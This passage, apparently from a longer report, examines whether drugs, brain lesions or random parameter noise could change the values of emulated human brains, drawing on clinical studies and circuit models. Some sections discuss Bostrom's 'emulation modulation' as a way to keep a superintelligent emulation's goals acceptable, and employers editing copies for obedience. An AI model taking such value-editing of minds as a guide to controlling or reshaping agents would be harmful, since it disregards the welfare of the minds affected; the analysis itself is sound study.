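DOMINION was an observational study in which doctors chose who got agonists, and those patients may already have been more prone to gambling. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 percent against 6.9 percent. They reported that age at diagnosis made little difference and that sex and other medicines made none.

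Following patients over time gives better evidence of cause. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2018) found that about 46 percent of patients developed such a disorder within five years. Higher doses and longer use of dopamine agonists were both associated with more disorders, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking the drugs.

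Corvol found no strong association with levodopa. This fits the idea that drugs acting on the same neuromodulator system can have quite different effects on behaviour, depending on which receptors they stimulate. Levodopa raises the level of dopamine, which acts on all five types of dopamine receptor. The common agonists mainly stimulate two types, one of which is most abundant in the parts of the striatum that deal with reward.

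In many cases, a patient who starts gambling has probably not acquired a new value. Some patients gamble away money they know their families need, hide it and wish they could stop, which looks more like a failure of restraint. An editor who wanted a lawyer with a taste for risky cases might get one who can't keep away from casinos. But if the lawyer came to endorse the gambling and arranged her life around it, it would be hard to say her values hadn't changed. Counting diagnoses does not distinguish people who endorse their gambling from people who wish they could stop.

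The effect also seems to occur in brains not damaged by Parkinson's disease. Penn Medicine mentions early case reports of the same problem in people who took dopamine agonists for restless legs syndrome or fibromyalgia.

### Lasting changes in personality

Antidepressant trials can help separate changes in mood from changes in more stable traits. In *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), Tony Tang of Northwestern University and his colleagues randomly assigned 240 depressed patients to the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Depression fell by 1.2 standard deviations in the placebo group, which was three-quarters of the improvement on the drug, according to Psychiatric News' *SSRIs Produce Positive Changes in Two Personality Traits*. But the placebo group's neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable) fell by only 0.18 standard deviations,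 and their extraversion hardly changed.

Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. If the matched placebo patients changed about as much as the whole placebo group, neuroticism fell by about 1.2 standard deviations on the drug. This is a rough guess because the placebo change was small, which makes the ratio unstable. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* (2016) also found that paroxetine reduced neuroticism more than a placebo did, even after adjustment for patients' psychological symptoms.

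The drug may do much less in people who are not depressed. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* (2012) tested a similar antidepressant on healthy relatives of depressed patients and found no major direct effect on neuroticism. These volunteers already had low to medium neuroticism, so they had less room to improve. Any template that an employer chose for being calm would also have less room to improve.

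These changes may also have little to do with values. Someone who worries less may speak up in meetings and take a riskier job while caring about the same things as before. The paroxetine trial measured personality and depression, not values, so even a shift of 1.2 standard deviations in neuroticism is compatible with no change in what patients valued.

Openness to experience is a better candidate, because questionnaires for it ask about people's readiness to reconsider moral and political convictions as well as their interest in art and ideas. In 2011, Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported that openness rose in healthy volunteers after a high dose of psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms. It was still higher more than a year later in those who had a mystical experience. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* (2018) found higher openness and extraversion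 and lower neuroticism in patients with severe depression three months after treatment. However, the study had no control group, and everyone in it knew they were getting the drug.

*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (2023) compared psilocybin with a conventional antidepressant, giving both groups psychological support. After six weeks, openness had risen by 0.23 with psilocybin and by 0.28 with escitalopram, so there was no sign that psilocybin raised it more. Both drugs might raise openness, but recovery from depression, the support or the patients' expectations could also explain the rise.

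If a brief drug experience does change people for a year, simulating one would be a convenient way to edit an emulation. The drug is gone within a day, so whatever persists must be in the brain's connections or other lasting parameters. An operator could simulate the drug for six hours, switch it off, wait a month and save a new template. Copies of that template would inherit the change even though every neuromodulator setting was back to normal. The effects of dopamine agonists, by contrast, would last only if the operator kept the changed setting in place.

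### Digital drugs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) suggested using the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs to shape what emulations want. He called this "emulation modulation" and considered it as one way to give a very capable mind acceptable goals. He argued that drugs can already alter people's values and motives to a limited extent, citing MDMA for empathy and oxytocin for trust, though he noted that their effects seem to vary a lot with circumstances. He thought future drugs may be more specific and predictable, and that emulation would speed up their development because controlled experiments would be easier and experimenters could reach any part of the brain directly. He left open whether the method could be precise enough to keep an emulation safe as it became superintelligent. He also expected ethical objections to slow the experiments, perhaps to the advantage of less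 scrupulous teams.

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, doubted that drugs belonged on the same list as the other methods he considered. Those methods were meant to deal with subtle errors, such as giving a machine a notion of human happiness that people would reject if they thought about it more. She found it hard to imagine a virtual drug that replaced such a notion with a truer one. If people could make such a drug, she argued, they would probably already understand how to specify values in general, and would have mostly solved the problem.

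The human evidence favours Grace on precision. A drug that makes people charge more for any pain, their own or a stranger's, is much less precise than one that corrects a particular idea of happiness. Bostrom's more modest claim that drugs can shift motives to a limited extent holds up reasonably well, though oxytocin was a poor example.

Mood looks easier to change than values. Bostrom expects that operators could easily adjust how pleasant an emulation's life feels, in a passage from the book reprinted in Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). The paroxetine trial is at least consistent with this, since a placebo improved patients' mood by more than a standard deviation.

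Grace's objection matters less to someone who screens edited copies by trial and error, because they do not need to aim an edit at a particular value.

Emulation would also remove several limits on human drug treatment:

- Doses could be exact. In the citalopram experiment everyone on the drug took the same 30 mg, but the lightest volunteer got twice as much per kilogram as the heaviest.
- An emulation has no gut or liver to harm, so an editor could go well beyond any dose a doctor would allow. This would not simply produce more of the same effect, because very strong serotonin stimulation causes agitation and confusion in living people.
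- A setting could be permanent, whereas a human drug wears off and patients forget their pills.

A permanent setting might have larger effects than a single dose. Among Corvol's patients, the length of treatment mattered as well as the dose, and in the Luxembourg group, impulse-control disorders became more common over two years in patients taking agonists. But a permanent setting might also have smaller effects if the emulation's receptors adapt.

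Adjusting neuromodulators by region instead of globally would let an editor shift values in more ways, but each shift would probably be smaller. Suppose turning serotonin up everywhere by one citalopram dose raises some value by 0.5 standard deviations, and turning it down lowers the value by as much. An editor who turns it up in half of the copies and down in the other half creates a spread of 0.5, the figure assumed in the previous section's selection example. Now suppose *m* regions contribute equally to the effect, and the editor turns each up or down at random in each copy. Most of the changes cancel out, so the spread is only 0.5/√*m*. With four regions it would be 0.25, and with a hundred it would be 0.05, which a test could easily miss.

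A drug that acts throughout the brain may barely shift a value because it strengthens the value through its effect on one region and weakens it through its effect on another. If so, an editor who could adjust the two regions separately might shift the value more than any drug has.

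## What does removing part of a brain do to values?

The best human evidence on ablation comes from people who have lost part of the brain to a stroke, a tumour or surgery. Some have changed far more than any volunteer in a drug experiment. Usually they have lost a restraint, such as guilt, or a drive, such as the will to start things. A few seem to have gained a new interest.

### What a lesion can show

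Scans of healthy people can show that a brain region is active during a moral decision, but the activity could be a by-product. If people start deciding differently after a lesion (an area of damaged tissue) in that region, the region probably influenced their decisions. This doesn't show that the values behind those decisions are located there. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson warned in 1874 that finding the damage that destroys speech is not the same as finding speech. Someone editing an emulated brain can ignore this distinction if they only want the effect.

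Much of the evidence concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) traces damage there to burst aneurysms, strokes, tumours and head injuries, none of which is confined to a single area. A stroke kills the tissue that one artery supplied, so many patients have lost the same combination of areas, and studying more of them won't reveal which loss mattered. An editor could delete the same areas from an emulation one at a time.

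Researchers also see an unrepresentative group of patients, because someone who turns to crime after a stroke is more likely to end up in a medical journal than someone who goes back to work. Since hardly anyone takes a personality test before having a stroke, researchers usually ask a relative what the patient used to be like. A woman who now lives with an irritable husband may remember him as calmer than he was.

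Studies of Vietnam veterans avoid some of these problems. Most of the veterans in *Areas of Brain Damage Underlying Increased Reports of Behavioral Disinhibition* had wounds from slow-moving fragments, which cause damage that doesn't follow blood vessels, and the researchers had data from before the injury. Grafman (1996) compared 279 veterans who had penetrating head wounds with 57 uninjured ones. Families described the men with ventromedial damage as more aggressive than uninjured men or those with damage elsewhere, though the aggression was mostly verbal. The total size of the wound made no difference.

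### Moral judgement without guilt

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six patients who had ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain with 12 patients who had damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. Of the six, four had damage from aneurysms and two from tumour surgery. Everyone answered 50 hypothetical questions, including 11 "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, and 21 "personal" ones, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

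The six patients answered the impersonal dilemmas much as everyone else did. In the personal ones, their odds of approving the harmful act were 2.8 times those of healthy people. The whole difference came from 13 dilemmas on which healthy people disagree, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group. There the odds ratio was 4.7, so if a healthy person would approve 40 percent of the time, a patient would approve about 76 percent. In the other eight, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the bother of caring for it, every patient rejected the harmful act.

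A standard conversion, ln(odds ratio) × √3/π, turns the odds ratio of 4.7 into a shift of about 0.85 standard deviations. Citalopram shifted the price of an electric shock by about 0.5 standard deviations. The comparison is loose because the first figure uses the spread of single answers and the second uses the spread between people. Six patients are also too few to estimate the size of an effect very precisely.

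Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving them, but no longer felt the horror that normally decides between those rules when they conflict. Five of the six had severely impaired empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143 and averaged 106.

The damage did not make them consistent utilitarians. In another study, people with such damage rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game than healthy people did, even though rejecting an offer leaves both players poorer. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. Ventromedial patients also tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect what the person intended, according to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*. An employer who deleted this region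 to make a lawyer weigh costs and benefits calmly might instead make her more likely to lose her temper over a bad offer.

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often lose drive. *Acquired Personality Disturbances Associated With Bilateral Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Region* (2000) compared seven patients who had this damage on both sides with 36 whose damage lay outside the prefrontal cortex. Blunted emotion and apathy were more common among the seven.

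### A change that reversed

In 2003, the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old Virginia schoolteacher who began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances towards his stepdaughter. He had a tumour in the right orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye socket. After surgeons removed it, he completed a treatment programme and went home. According to BBC Science Focus' *Can a head injury make you more prone to criminal behaviour?*, he began secretly collecting pornography again the following year, and a scan showed the tumour growing back. He then had a second operation.

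For a single case, this is unusually good evidence, because the behaviour appeared with the tumour, stopped after its removal and returned when it grew back. A lifelong difference between him and other people can't explain those changes. The sequence also suggests that the tumour was disturbing tissue that could still work. An editor could imitate this by silencing a region and later switching it back on.

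It is harder to tell what the tumour changed. According to CBS News, the man did not remember having abnormal sexual urges for most of his life. He may have acquired a new desire, or lost control over one he had barely noticed or did not want to admit. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases in which men (and one woman) behaved this way after a brain disorder. Their average age at onset was about 53, and most had also committed other impulsive acts, sexual and otherwise. Joyal concludes that they had mostly lost restraint rather than acquired a new sexual interest. Only five of the 26 patients whose earlier interests were on record had shown a sexual interest in children before, but people tend to hide this interest, so the true number could be higher.

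Such cases are also very rare. The neurosurgeon Patrick Kelly told CBS News that he had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic, but had never seen one have this effect.

### Different lesions, similar crimes

Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, found 17 published cases of people who had started to commit crimes after a brain lesion. The lesions were in several parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and no region was damaged in all 17. The researchers therefore used lesion network mapping to look for a shared network. They marked each lesion's location on a standard brain, then used scans of healthy people to find areas whose activity rose and fell with activity at that location. All 17 lesion locations were connected to the same network, which includes areas involved in morality and in weighing rewards. Another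 23 cases, in which the lesion's timing was less certain, gave the same result.

The method itself is now in doubt. Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argue in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (2026) that it produces much the same network for almost any condition, and even for random lesions. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let *C* be the table of correlations between all locations in healthy brains, and let *l* be a list of how often the patients' lesions hit each location. Averaging the patients' maps gives

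*m* = *Cl*

If the lesions are widely scattered, *l* is nearly flat, so *m* mostly picks out the areas with the most connections in everybody's brain. The calculation doesn't use the patients' symptoms.

Researchers still use the method. The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* describes how Siddiqi, a researcher, once worried about the same similarity between maps but became convinced that the results were real. Siddiqi's group has since completed clinical trials that use the maps to choose targets for treating anxiety and depression. Darby and colleagues can also point out that lesions behind four other syndromes gave a different pattern, though this could be just because those lesions tended to be in different places.

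The cases themselves also have problems, and Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour* collects several. Huw Williams, a neuropsychologist, wondered about the people with similar lesions who never offended. Graeme Fairchild, a psychologist, pointed out that people who fight and drive drunk are more likely to injure their heads in the first place. But Williams added that brain injury in general is associated with about twice the usual risk of crime.

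The lesions are scattered whether or not the disputed mathematics holds up. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 61 lesions that preceded new aggression. The most common sites were the frontal lobe (23 cases) and the temporal lobe (22). Twenty-nine of the patients also appear in Darby's collection, so the two aren't independent. If damage in so many places can lead to similar behaviour, an editor who deletes a thousand different pieces of brain should expect far fewer than a thousand different sets of values.

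### Life without fear

Damage to the amygdala has a narrower effect, mainly on fear. A rare genetic disease destroyed both amygdalae of a woman known as S.M. In 2011, Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported taking her to an exotic pet shop and a haunted house. She had told them that she hated snakes, but she held one and repeatedly asked to touch the more dangerous ones. Nothing in the haunted house or in a series of horror films frightened her.

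Two years later, the same group had S.M. and two other patients with similar damage breathe air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. All three panicked. The damage had evidently left the capacity for fear intact but removed the route by which snakes and strangers normally trigger it.

It may also have changed how the patients valued money. Most people refuse an even bet to win or lose $50, and want a possible gain well above the possible loss before they accept. In 2010, Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs found no such reluctance in S.M. and another patient, although both responded normally to changes in a bet's average payoff and its risk. Two patients are too few to be conclusive, but this is the clearest example here of a deletion that changed how heavily people weigh one thing they care about against another, apparently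 without impairing their arithmetic. An employer who wanted bold lawyers might be tempted to make the same deletion, but those lawyers might also trust people whom anyone else would avoid.

### Lobotomy and what came after it

Surgeons once made crude edits to human brains on purpose. In 1935, the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz and the surgeon Pedro Almeida Lima began destroying some connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain in psychiatric patients. Moniz thought that sick thoughts ran in fixed circuits and that breaking the connections would free the patient from them, but he could not tell which connections carried which thoughts. Of the first 20 patients, he counted seven as recovered, seven as improved and six as unchanged. American surgeons later performed roughly 40,000 such operations, known as lobotomies.

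Many patients became calmer, but many also stopped doing things on their own initiative and could sit for hours unless somebody told them to wash, eat or go out. They said tactless things, and relatives complained that their affection had become shallow. Walter Freeman and James Watts, who popularised the operation in the United States, themselves described laziness and tactlessness as common results. Surgeons also operated on people with cancer and other painful diseases, and these patients often reported afterwards that the pain was still there but no longer bothered them. This effect is especially relevant to an employer who wants a copy to mind hardship less.

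Good measurements are scarce because surgeons rarely had a comparison group and often judged success by whether a patient could leave the hospital or was easier to manage in it. Patients who no longer cared about anything could easily count as successes because they were easier to manage. A firm that screened edited copies for obedience would likewise risk approving copies that no longer cared about anything.

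Modern operations destroy far less tissue, and surgeons offer them mainly to people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who have not improved with drugs or therapy. In a cingulotomy, the surgeon makes a lesion about a centimetre wide in the cingulate cortex on each side. Sameer Sheth and colleagues reported in 2013 that 47 percent of 64 patients had a full response about five years later, some after further surgery. Most people with this disorder do not want their compulsions, so losing them is not obviously a change in values.

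Smaller lesions can still affect drive and restraint. In 2008, Christian Rück and colleagues published a long-term follow-up of 25 patients treated with capsulotomy, which cuts fibres running between the frontal lobes and deeper structures. Twelve had improved substantially, but ten had significant problems with planning, apathy or disinhibition. Six of those ten had received high doses of radiation or more than one operation. Smaller, better-aimed cuts do seem to help, but surgeons learned where to aim only after decades of operating on people.

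### Patients who improved

In *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event* (2020), King, Manzel and colleagues asked relatives or friends of 97 patients to rate the patients' personalities before and after a stroke, tumour operation or similar event. According to *When personality changes from bad to good* (2018), 22 patients (23 percent) had changed for the better, 54 (56 percent) had changed for the worse and 21 had not changed. To count as improved, a patient had to get better in at least one of five areas, such as irritability or distress.

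The patients who improved had been more troubled than the others beforehand. King and colleagues suggest that the damage dampened emotions that had been too strong. Faulty memory would also produce this pattern, because a patient whose relative remembers their earlier behaviour as worse than it was will appear both more troubled before the damage and improved after it. But faulty memory alone should not link improvement to any particular part of the brain, and improvement was most consistently linked to damage to the very front of both frontal lobes and to a nearby region on the right. An editor who knew only this could do somewhat better than deleting tissue at random, at least when the template is bad-tempered.

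It is unclear whether this would carry over to other injuries. Burns, Jones and colleagues (2026) found in *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* that such changes are common and lasting, but could not clearly link them to the site of the damage. This may be because blows to the head tend to damage many parts of the brain at once.

### Silencing a simulated fly

Modellers have already tried ablation on the simulated fly, though it has no hunger or long-term memory. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, silenced other neurons and checked whether the motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube still fired. They used the results to predict which neurons a living fly needs to start feeding, and experiments on flies largely confirmed the predictions.

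This is a screen for deletions that disrupt a reflex. A fly that fails to extend its feeding tube may no longer want sugar, may be unable to detect it, or may have lost only the command to move, and we can't tell which from the firing of one motor neuron. Similarly, if an emulated lawyer stopped answering her email after a deletion, we couldn't tell from that alone whether her values had changed.

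Newer maps that include the nerve cord have let researchers take deletion much further. In 2025, Sarah Pugliese and colleagues simulated the nerve cord circuits that move a fly's legs. They activated a single command neuron from the brain, which produced a walking-like rhythm, and then gradually removed other neurons as long as the rhythm continued. Three neurons remained, two excitatory and one inhibitory. Those three can maintain the rhythm, but they can't steer or recover from a stumble, and a procedure that checks only for rhythm won't detect these losses.

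The map of the male fly makes a more relevant experiment possible. The neurons that differ between the sexes include a cluster called P1, which helps start courtship. Silencing P1 in living males makes them court less. If silencing P1 in a simulated male removed its response to females but left it feeding and walking normally, that would be a fair model of deleting a drive.

### Could an employer discard half a brain?

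In *General evolvable brains*, Hanson suggests that people who run emulations could remove the parts of the brain a particular job doesn't need. He guesses that for many jobs they could cut 50 to 90 percent of the brain before performance suffered too much. He compares the brain to the metabolism of a bacterium, which has many more enzymes than it needs in any one environment. The spare enzymes make it easier for evolution to find new combinations. He also cites a toy problem with logic gates, where four gates can produce any required behaviour but blind search needs about sixteen to find it.

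If Hanson is right, investors would have a very strong incentive to cut. Suppose the cost of running a copy is proportional to how much of the brain remains. Halving the brain would double the number of copies a dollar buys, so an investor would gain if the lawyer kept more than half her output. With 90 percent of the brain removed, the investor would gain if she kept more than a tenth of her output.

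The gate example doesn't support cuts this deep, though. Four gates would suffice, but a working circuit of sixteen found by blind search may use ten of them, and getting down to four would take a redesign, which a crude editor can't do. Hanson also notes that losing half a brain might not greatly reduce performance. The best-known cases are children who had one hemisphere removed for severe epilepsy. Many of them go on to talk and attend school, but their remaining hemisphere had years to take over, and often the lost one had never worked properly. An adult who suddenly loses the left hemisphere usually loses most language and could no longer practice contract law.

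The cerebellum is best known for coordinating movement, but removing it may also change personality. In 1998, Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described patients with cerebellar damage who had trouble planning and whose emotions were blunted or inappropriate. Someone running emulations might still want to remove the cerebellum, because it contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons. If the cost of running an emulation depends on the number of neurons, removing it would save most of the money, and an emulated lawyer without a body would have little need for balance.

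A more modest version of Hanson's idea is plausible, since some of Koenigs's patients would have done well on any written test of legal reasoning. It is worrying for the same reason. If an employer deletes regions one by one and keeps each deletion that doesn't lower the quality of the contracts, the copies could lose guilt and empathy without the employer intending it or finding out. The loss might show over a longer period, since Joyal's review includes a man with ventromedial damage who could no longer handle money or hold a job. But an employer who replaced each copy every few days, as Shulman proposed, might never run one long enough to see it.

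### Can deletion add a value?

Suppose a copy's liking for an option is

*A* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is something about the option, such as the pay or the harm to a stranger, and each *w* is how much the copy cares about it. In the simplest case, a deletion sets one *w* to zero. If a job offers 10 points' worth of pay and causes 15 points' worth of harm to others, the copy turns it down at −5. Without the second weight, it accepts at +10. The choice reverses even though nothing new has entered the sum. In 2007, Nasir Naqvi and colleagues found a real example of a lost drive: smokers with damage to the insula, a region folded inside the cortex, were more likely than other brain-damaged smokers to quit easily and feel no further urge to smoke.

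Deletion can also strengthen a weight if the missing tissue was suppressing it. Mendez and Parand (2020), in *Positive Emotions from Brain Injury*, describe a 63-year-old man who had been depressed and suicidal before a gunshot destroyed much of his right frontal lobe. Afterwards he was content and made puns. They suggest the wound released deeper reward centres from control. This is mainly a change in mood, but the same mechanism could release a desire.

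Hippocampal damage can push moral judgement in the opposite direction from ventromedial damage. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients who had lost the hippocampus on both sides were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, and became more emotionally aroused during the task. People with such damage also have trouble imagining scenes, so these patients may have cared as much as anyone about the people they could save but been unable to picture them.

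Convictions can grow stronger too. Erik Asp, Kanchna Ramchandran and Daniel Tranel reported in *Authoritarianism, religious fundamentalism, and the human prefrontal cortex* (2012) that ten patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage scored higher on authoritarianism and religious fundamentalism than patients with damage elsewhere. The researchers think people need this region to doubt what they hear, so they explain this change as a loss of restraint too. If they are right, the content of the new conviction would depend on what the patient heard, and an editor could supply that content.

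The best counterexample is a love of food that appears after brain damage. In 1997, Marianne Regard and Theodor Landis reported that 36 of 723 patients with brain lesions, or 5 percent, had become preoccupied with fine dining, nearly all of them after damage towards the front of the right hemisphere. One was a political journalist who had shown no special interest in food before a stroke. He went back to work as a restaurant columnist and did not regard his new passion as an affliction. The damage seems to have made an ordinary pleasure matter much more to him. It can't have supplied his knowledge of restaurants, or even a taste for good food, which most people have to some degree.

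## What would random noise in an emulation's parameters change?

Parameter noise disturbs everything slightly, unlike deleting tissue, which destroys a few things completely. If an editor multiplies every connection strength in an emulated brain by its own random factor, most of the disturbances cancel out. Copies made this way would probably have nearly the same values as one another, and noise strong enough to make their values differ might well wreck the copies first. Applying one random factor to a whole cell type or region avoids this cancellation, and may shift a value hundreds or thousands of times as far with changes of the same size.

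### Why independent noise cancels

Suppose a trait *T*, such as how much the emulated lawyer cares about comfort, depends on *N* parameters. If an edit changes each parameter by a small amount *δ*, the trait moves by about

Δ*T* = *a*₁*δ*₁ + *a*₂*δ*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*δ*ₙ

where each *a* is the trait's sensitivity to one parameter. In the simplest case all the sensitivities are equal, and changing every parameter by one unit moves the trait by one unit, so each *a* is 1/*N*.

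A shared shift adds one random number, with standard deviation *s*, to every parameter. The trait moves by that number, so its standard deviation across many copies is also *s*. Independent noise adds a separate random number, with the same standard deviation, to each of the *N* parameters. Each number contributes a variance of (*s*/*N*)² to the trait. Because the numbers are independent, their variances add up to *N* × (*s*/*N*)² = *s*²/*N*, which gives a standard deviation of *s*/√*N*. With a million parameters, independent noise typically moves the trait a thousandth as far as a shared shift does.

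There are also intermediate cases. Suppose a shared shift in a million connections makes copies vary in some value by 0.5 standard deviations, which is about the size of the effect an ordinary dose of citalopram has on the price people put on an electric shock. Suppose also that one run of an employer's test has a random error of 0.5 standard deviations. The last column below shows how many runs per copy the employer would have to average for true differences to make up half the variance in the scores.

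| The editor draws a new random number for | Spread in the value | Runs per copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole set of connections | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each of 100 equal regions | 0.05 | 100 |
| Each of 10,000 cells | 0.005 | 10,000 |
| Each of 1,000,000 connections | 0.0005 | 1,000,000 |

In the bottom row, some copies do value comfort less than others, but identifying them with even moderate accuracy would take a million runs of each copy.

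### When sensitivities are unequal

If the sensitivities differ, independent noise spreads the trait by *s*√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …), and a shared shift spreads it by *s* times the size of the plain sum *a*₁ + *a*₂ + …. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, use the first formula to explain why random changes can improve artificial networks with billions of parameters. Parameters that don't affect a trait have zero sensitivity, so adding them doesn't reduce the effect of noise on it, and *N* should count only the parameters that the trait depends on. If one of the lawyer's values depended on just 100 connections, independent noise would move it a tenth as far as a shared shift, not a thousandth.

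A shared shift can also have no effect, because its effects cancel out if half the connections push a value up and the other half push it down equally hard. Independent noise would still have the same small effect as before. A specific conviction, stored as a pattern of strong and weak connections, might be like this. Turning a whole cell type up or down is more likely to change something general, such as how much the lawyer minds unpleasantness of any kind.

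Opposing inputs also make single neurons more sensitive to noise. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 active inputs, each of strength 1, and every strength has an independent error of 5 percent. The errors add up to about 5. If all the inputs excite the cell, that is 0.05 percent of the net input. But if 5,050 inputs excite it and 4,950 inhibit it, the net input is only 100, and an error of 5 is 5 percent of that. Many neurons in the cortex do receive nearly balanced excitation and inhibition. Their errors can still average out in a trait that depends on thousands of such neurons, but not in one that depends on a few.

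### Damage without difference

Noise also has an effect that doesn't cancel. In a well-tuned system, a small change to any parameter in either direction makes performance slightly worse. The loss is roughly

*L* = ½(*q*₁*δ*₁² + *q*₂*δ*₂² + …)

where each *q* is the sharpness of the decline for one parameter. Every term is positive, so the losses pile up instead of cancelling. They also pile up to nearly the same total in every copy. If all *N* parameters have the same *q*, the average loss is √(*N*/2) times as large as its standard deviation across copies, which is about 707 times for a million parameters. Noise that costs the lawyer 10 points on a legal exam would cost nearly every copy of her 10 points, give or take 0.014.

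Damage rises with the square of the noise, while differences in values rise only in proportion to it. Halving the noise halves the differences and quarters the damage, so very gentle noise is nearly harmless, but its effects on values are too small to find. To get the spread in the last row of the table up to 0.5, an editor would need noise 1,000 times as strong, which by this formula would do a million times the damage. (The formula would stop working long before that.)

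The lawyer's values could shift in the same uniform way. If, for example, noise anywhere in the frontal lobes tends to make people a little more apathetic, every noisy copy would be more apathetic than the template by about the same amount. An employer who liked the change could keep it, but the copies would differ too little for further selection to have much effect.

Strong random noise can shift every copy in the same direction. Suppose an editor adds noise as large as the connection strengths, and sets any strength that falls below zero to zero. Cutting off the negative values raises the average strength by about 8 percent in every copy.

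### Thresholds

These formulas assume that doubling an edit doubles its effect on a trait, which stops being true when the edit breaks something. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, built 100 versions of the three-neuron model of the crab's stomach rhythm, with different settings but similar behaviour. They then multiplied each setting by its own random factor, trying 1,000 combinations at each noise level. At the highest level, a factor could be anything from zero to two. The share of circuits that kept a normal rhythm fell along an S-shaped curve as the noise increased. A circuit that has lost its rhythm may have a silent cell, or cells that fire without pause, rather than a slightly altered rhythm.

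All 100 versions tolerated noise in the seven connections better than noise in the 27 settings that control the cells' own electrical currents. The comparison is not quite fair, because changing 27 numbers gives a circuit more chances to fail than changing seven. But Fournier and colleagues also varied settings two at a time in two of the models. In one, when they varied a pair of currents in one cell, 49 to 58 percent of the area they explored gave a normal rhythm, compared with 62 to 94 percent for a pair of connections. All the connections in this circuit are inhibitory, and they warn that a circuit dominated by excitation may behave differently.

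In a brain, the same distinction would give noise in cell settings a larger effect than noise in connections. A cell's sodium current affects its response to all of its thousands of inputs, so a random change to that current shifts all those responses together. Noise in cell settings also averages out less, because there are far fewer cells than connections.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

Biological systems are usually very sensitive to some combinations of parameter changes and barely affected by others. If an editor strengthens both a current that excites a neuron and one that inhibits it, the neuron may behave much as before. If the editor strengthens the excitatory current and weakens the inhibitory one, the neuron may never stop firing. Modellers call the first combination a sloppy direction and the second a stiff one.

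Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, looked for such directions in 17 published models of processes including daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling inside cells. Every model had them. In all but one, the squared change in behaviour was more than a million times as large for a step along the stiffest direction as for an equal step along the sloppiest. The stiff directions often mixed many parameters, so an editor couldn't find them by checking which single parameters matter most. None of the 17 was a model of a brain circuit, though the same pattern has turned up in very different models, such as those of the forces between atoms.

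Independent noise pushes a system equally in all directions, so the few stiff ones produce most of the effect. One of the 17 models has 48 parameters. If its sensitivities were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and spanned a factor of a million, noise would act as if the model had about seven equally sensitive directions. The average damage would then be about twice the spread in damage between copies, instead of about five times the spread with 48 equal directions. If brains are like this, noisy copies would differ more than the simple formula implies. The ideal direction for an editor would be stiff for values and sloppy for competence. Nobody knows whether brains have many such directions, and random noise would push just as hard along those that are stiff for competence.

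A circuit can have an enormous number of good settings and still break if someone picks new ones at random. In the stomach circuit simulations by Prinz and colleagues, the working circuits had very varied settings but were a small minority of those simulated. Even by a looser standard, which required only that the neurons fire in the right order without overlapping in the wrong places, 80 percent failed.

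Some features also depended on far fewer parameters than others. The speed of a working rhythm depended mainly on which version of the pacemaker cell the circuit contained. So noise in the connections would rarely have changed the speed of a circuit that kept working, but a single change to the pacemaker could have. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how widely real circuits vary. The differences that Marder later reported between living crabs partly answer their objection.

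### Brains replace their own connections

Living brains already undergo something like connection noise. Most excitatory connections in the cortex sit on spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's branches, which appear and disappear throughout life. Rais and Wiegert (2026), in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, imaged 929 spines in five awake mice every four days for 16 days. Only 19.7 percent were present in every session, and nearly half came and went. When they stimulated the neurons that feed into these branches, different spines responded on different days, but the number of responding spines and each branch's overall response stayed about the same.

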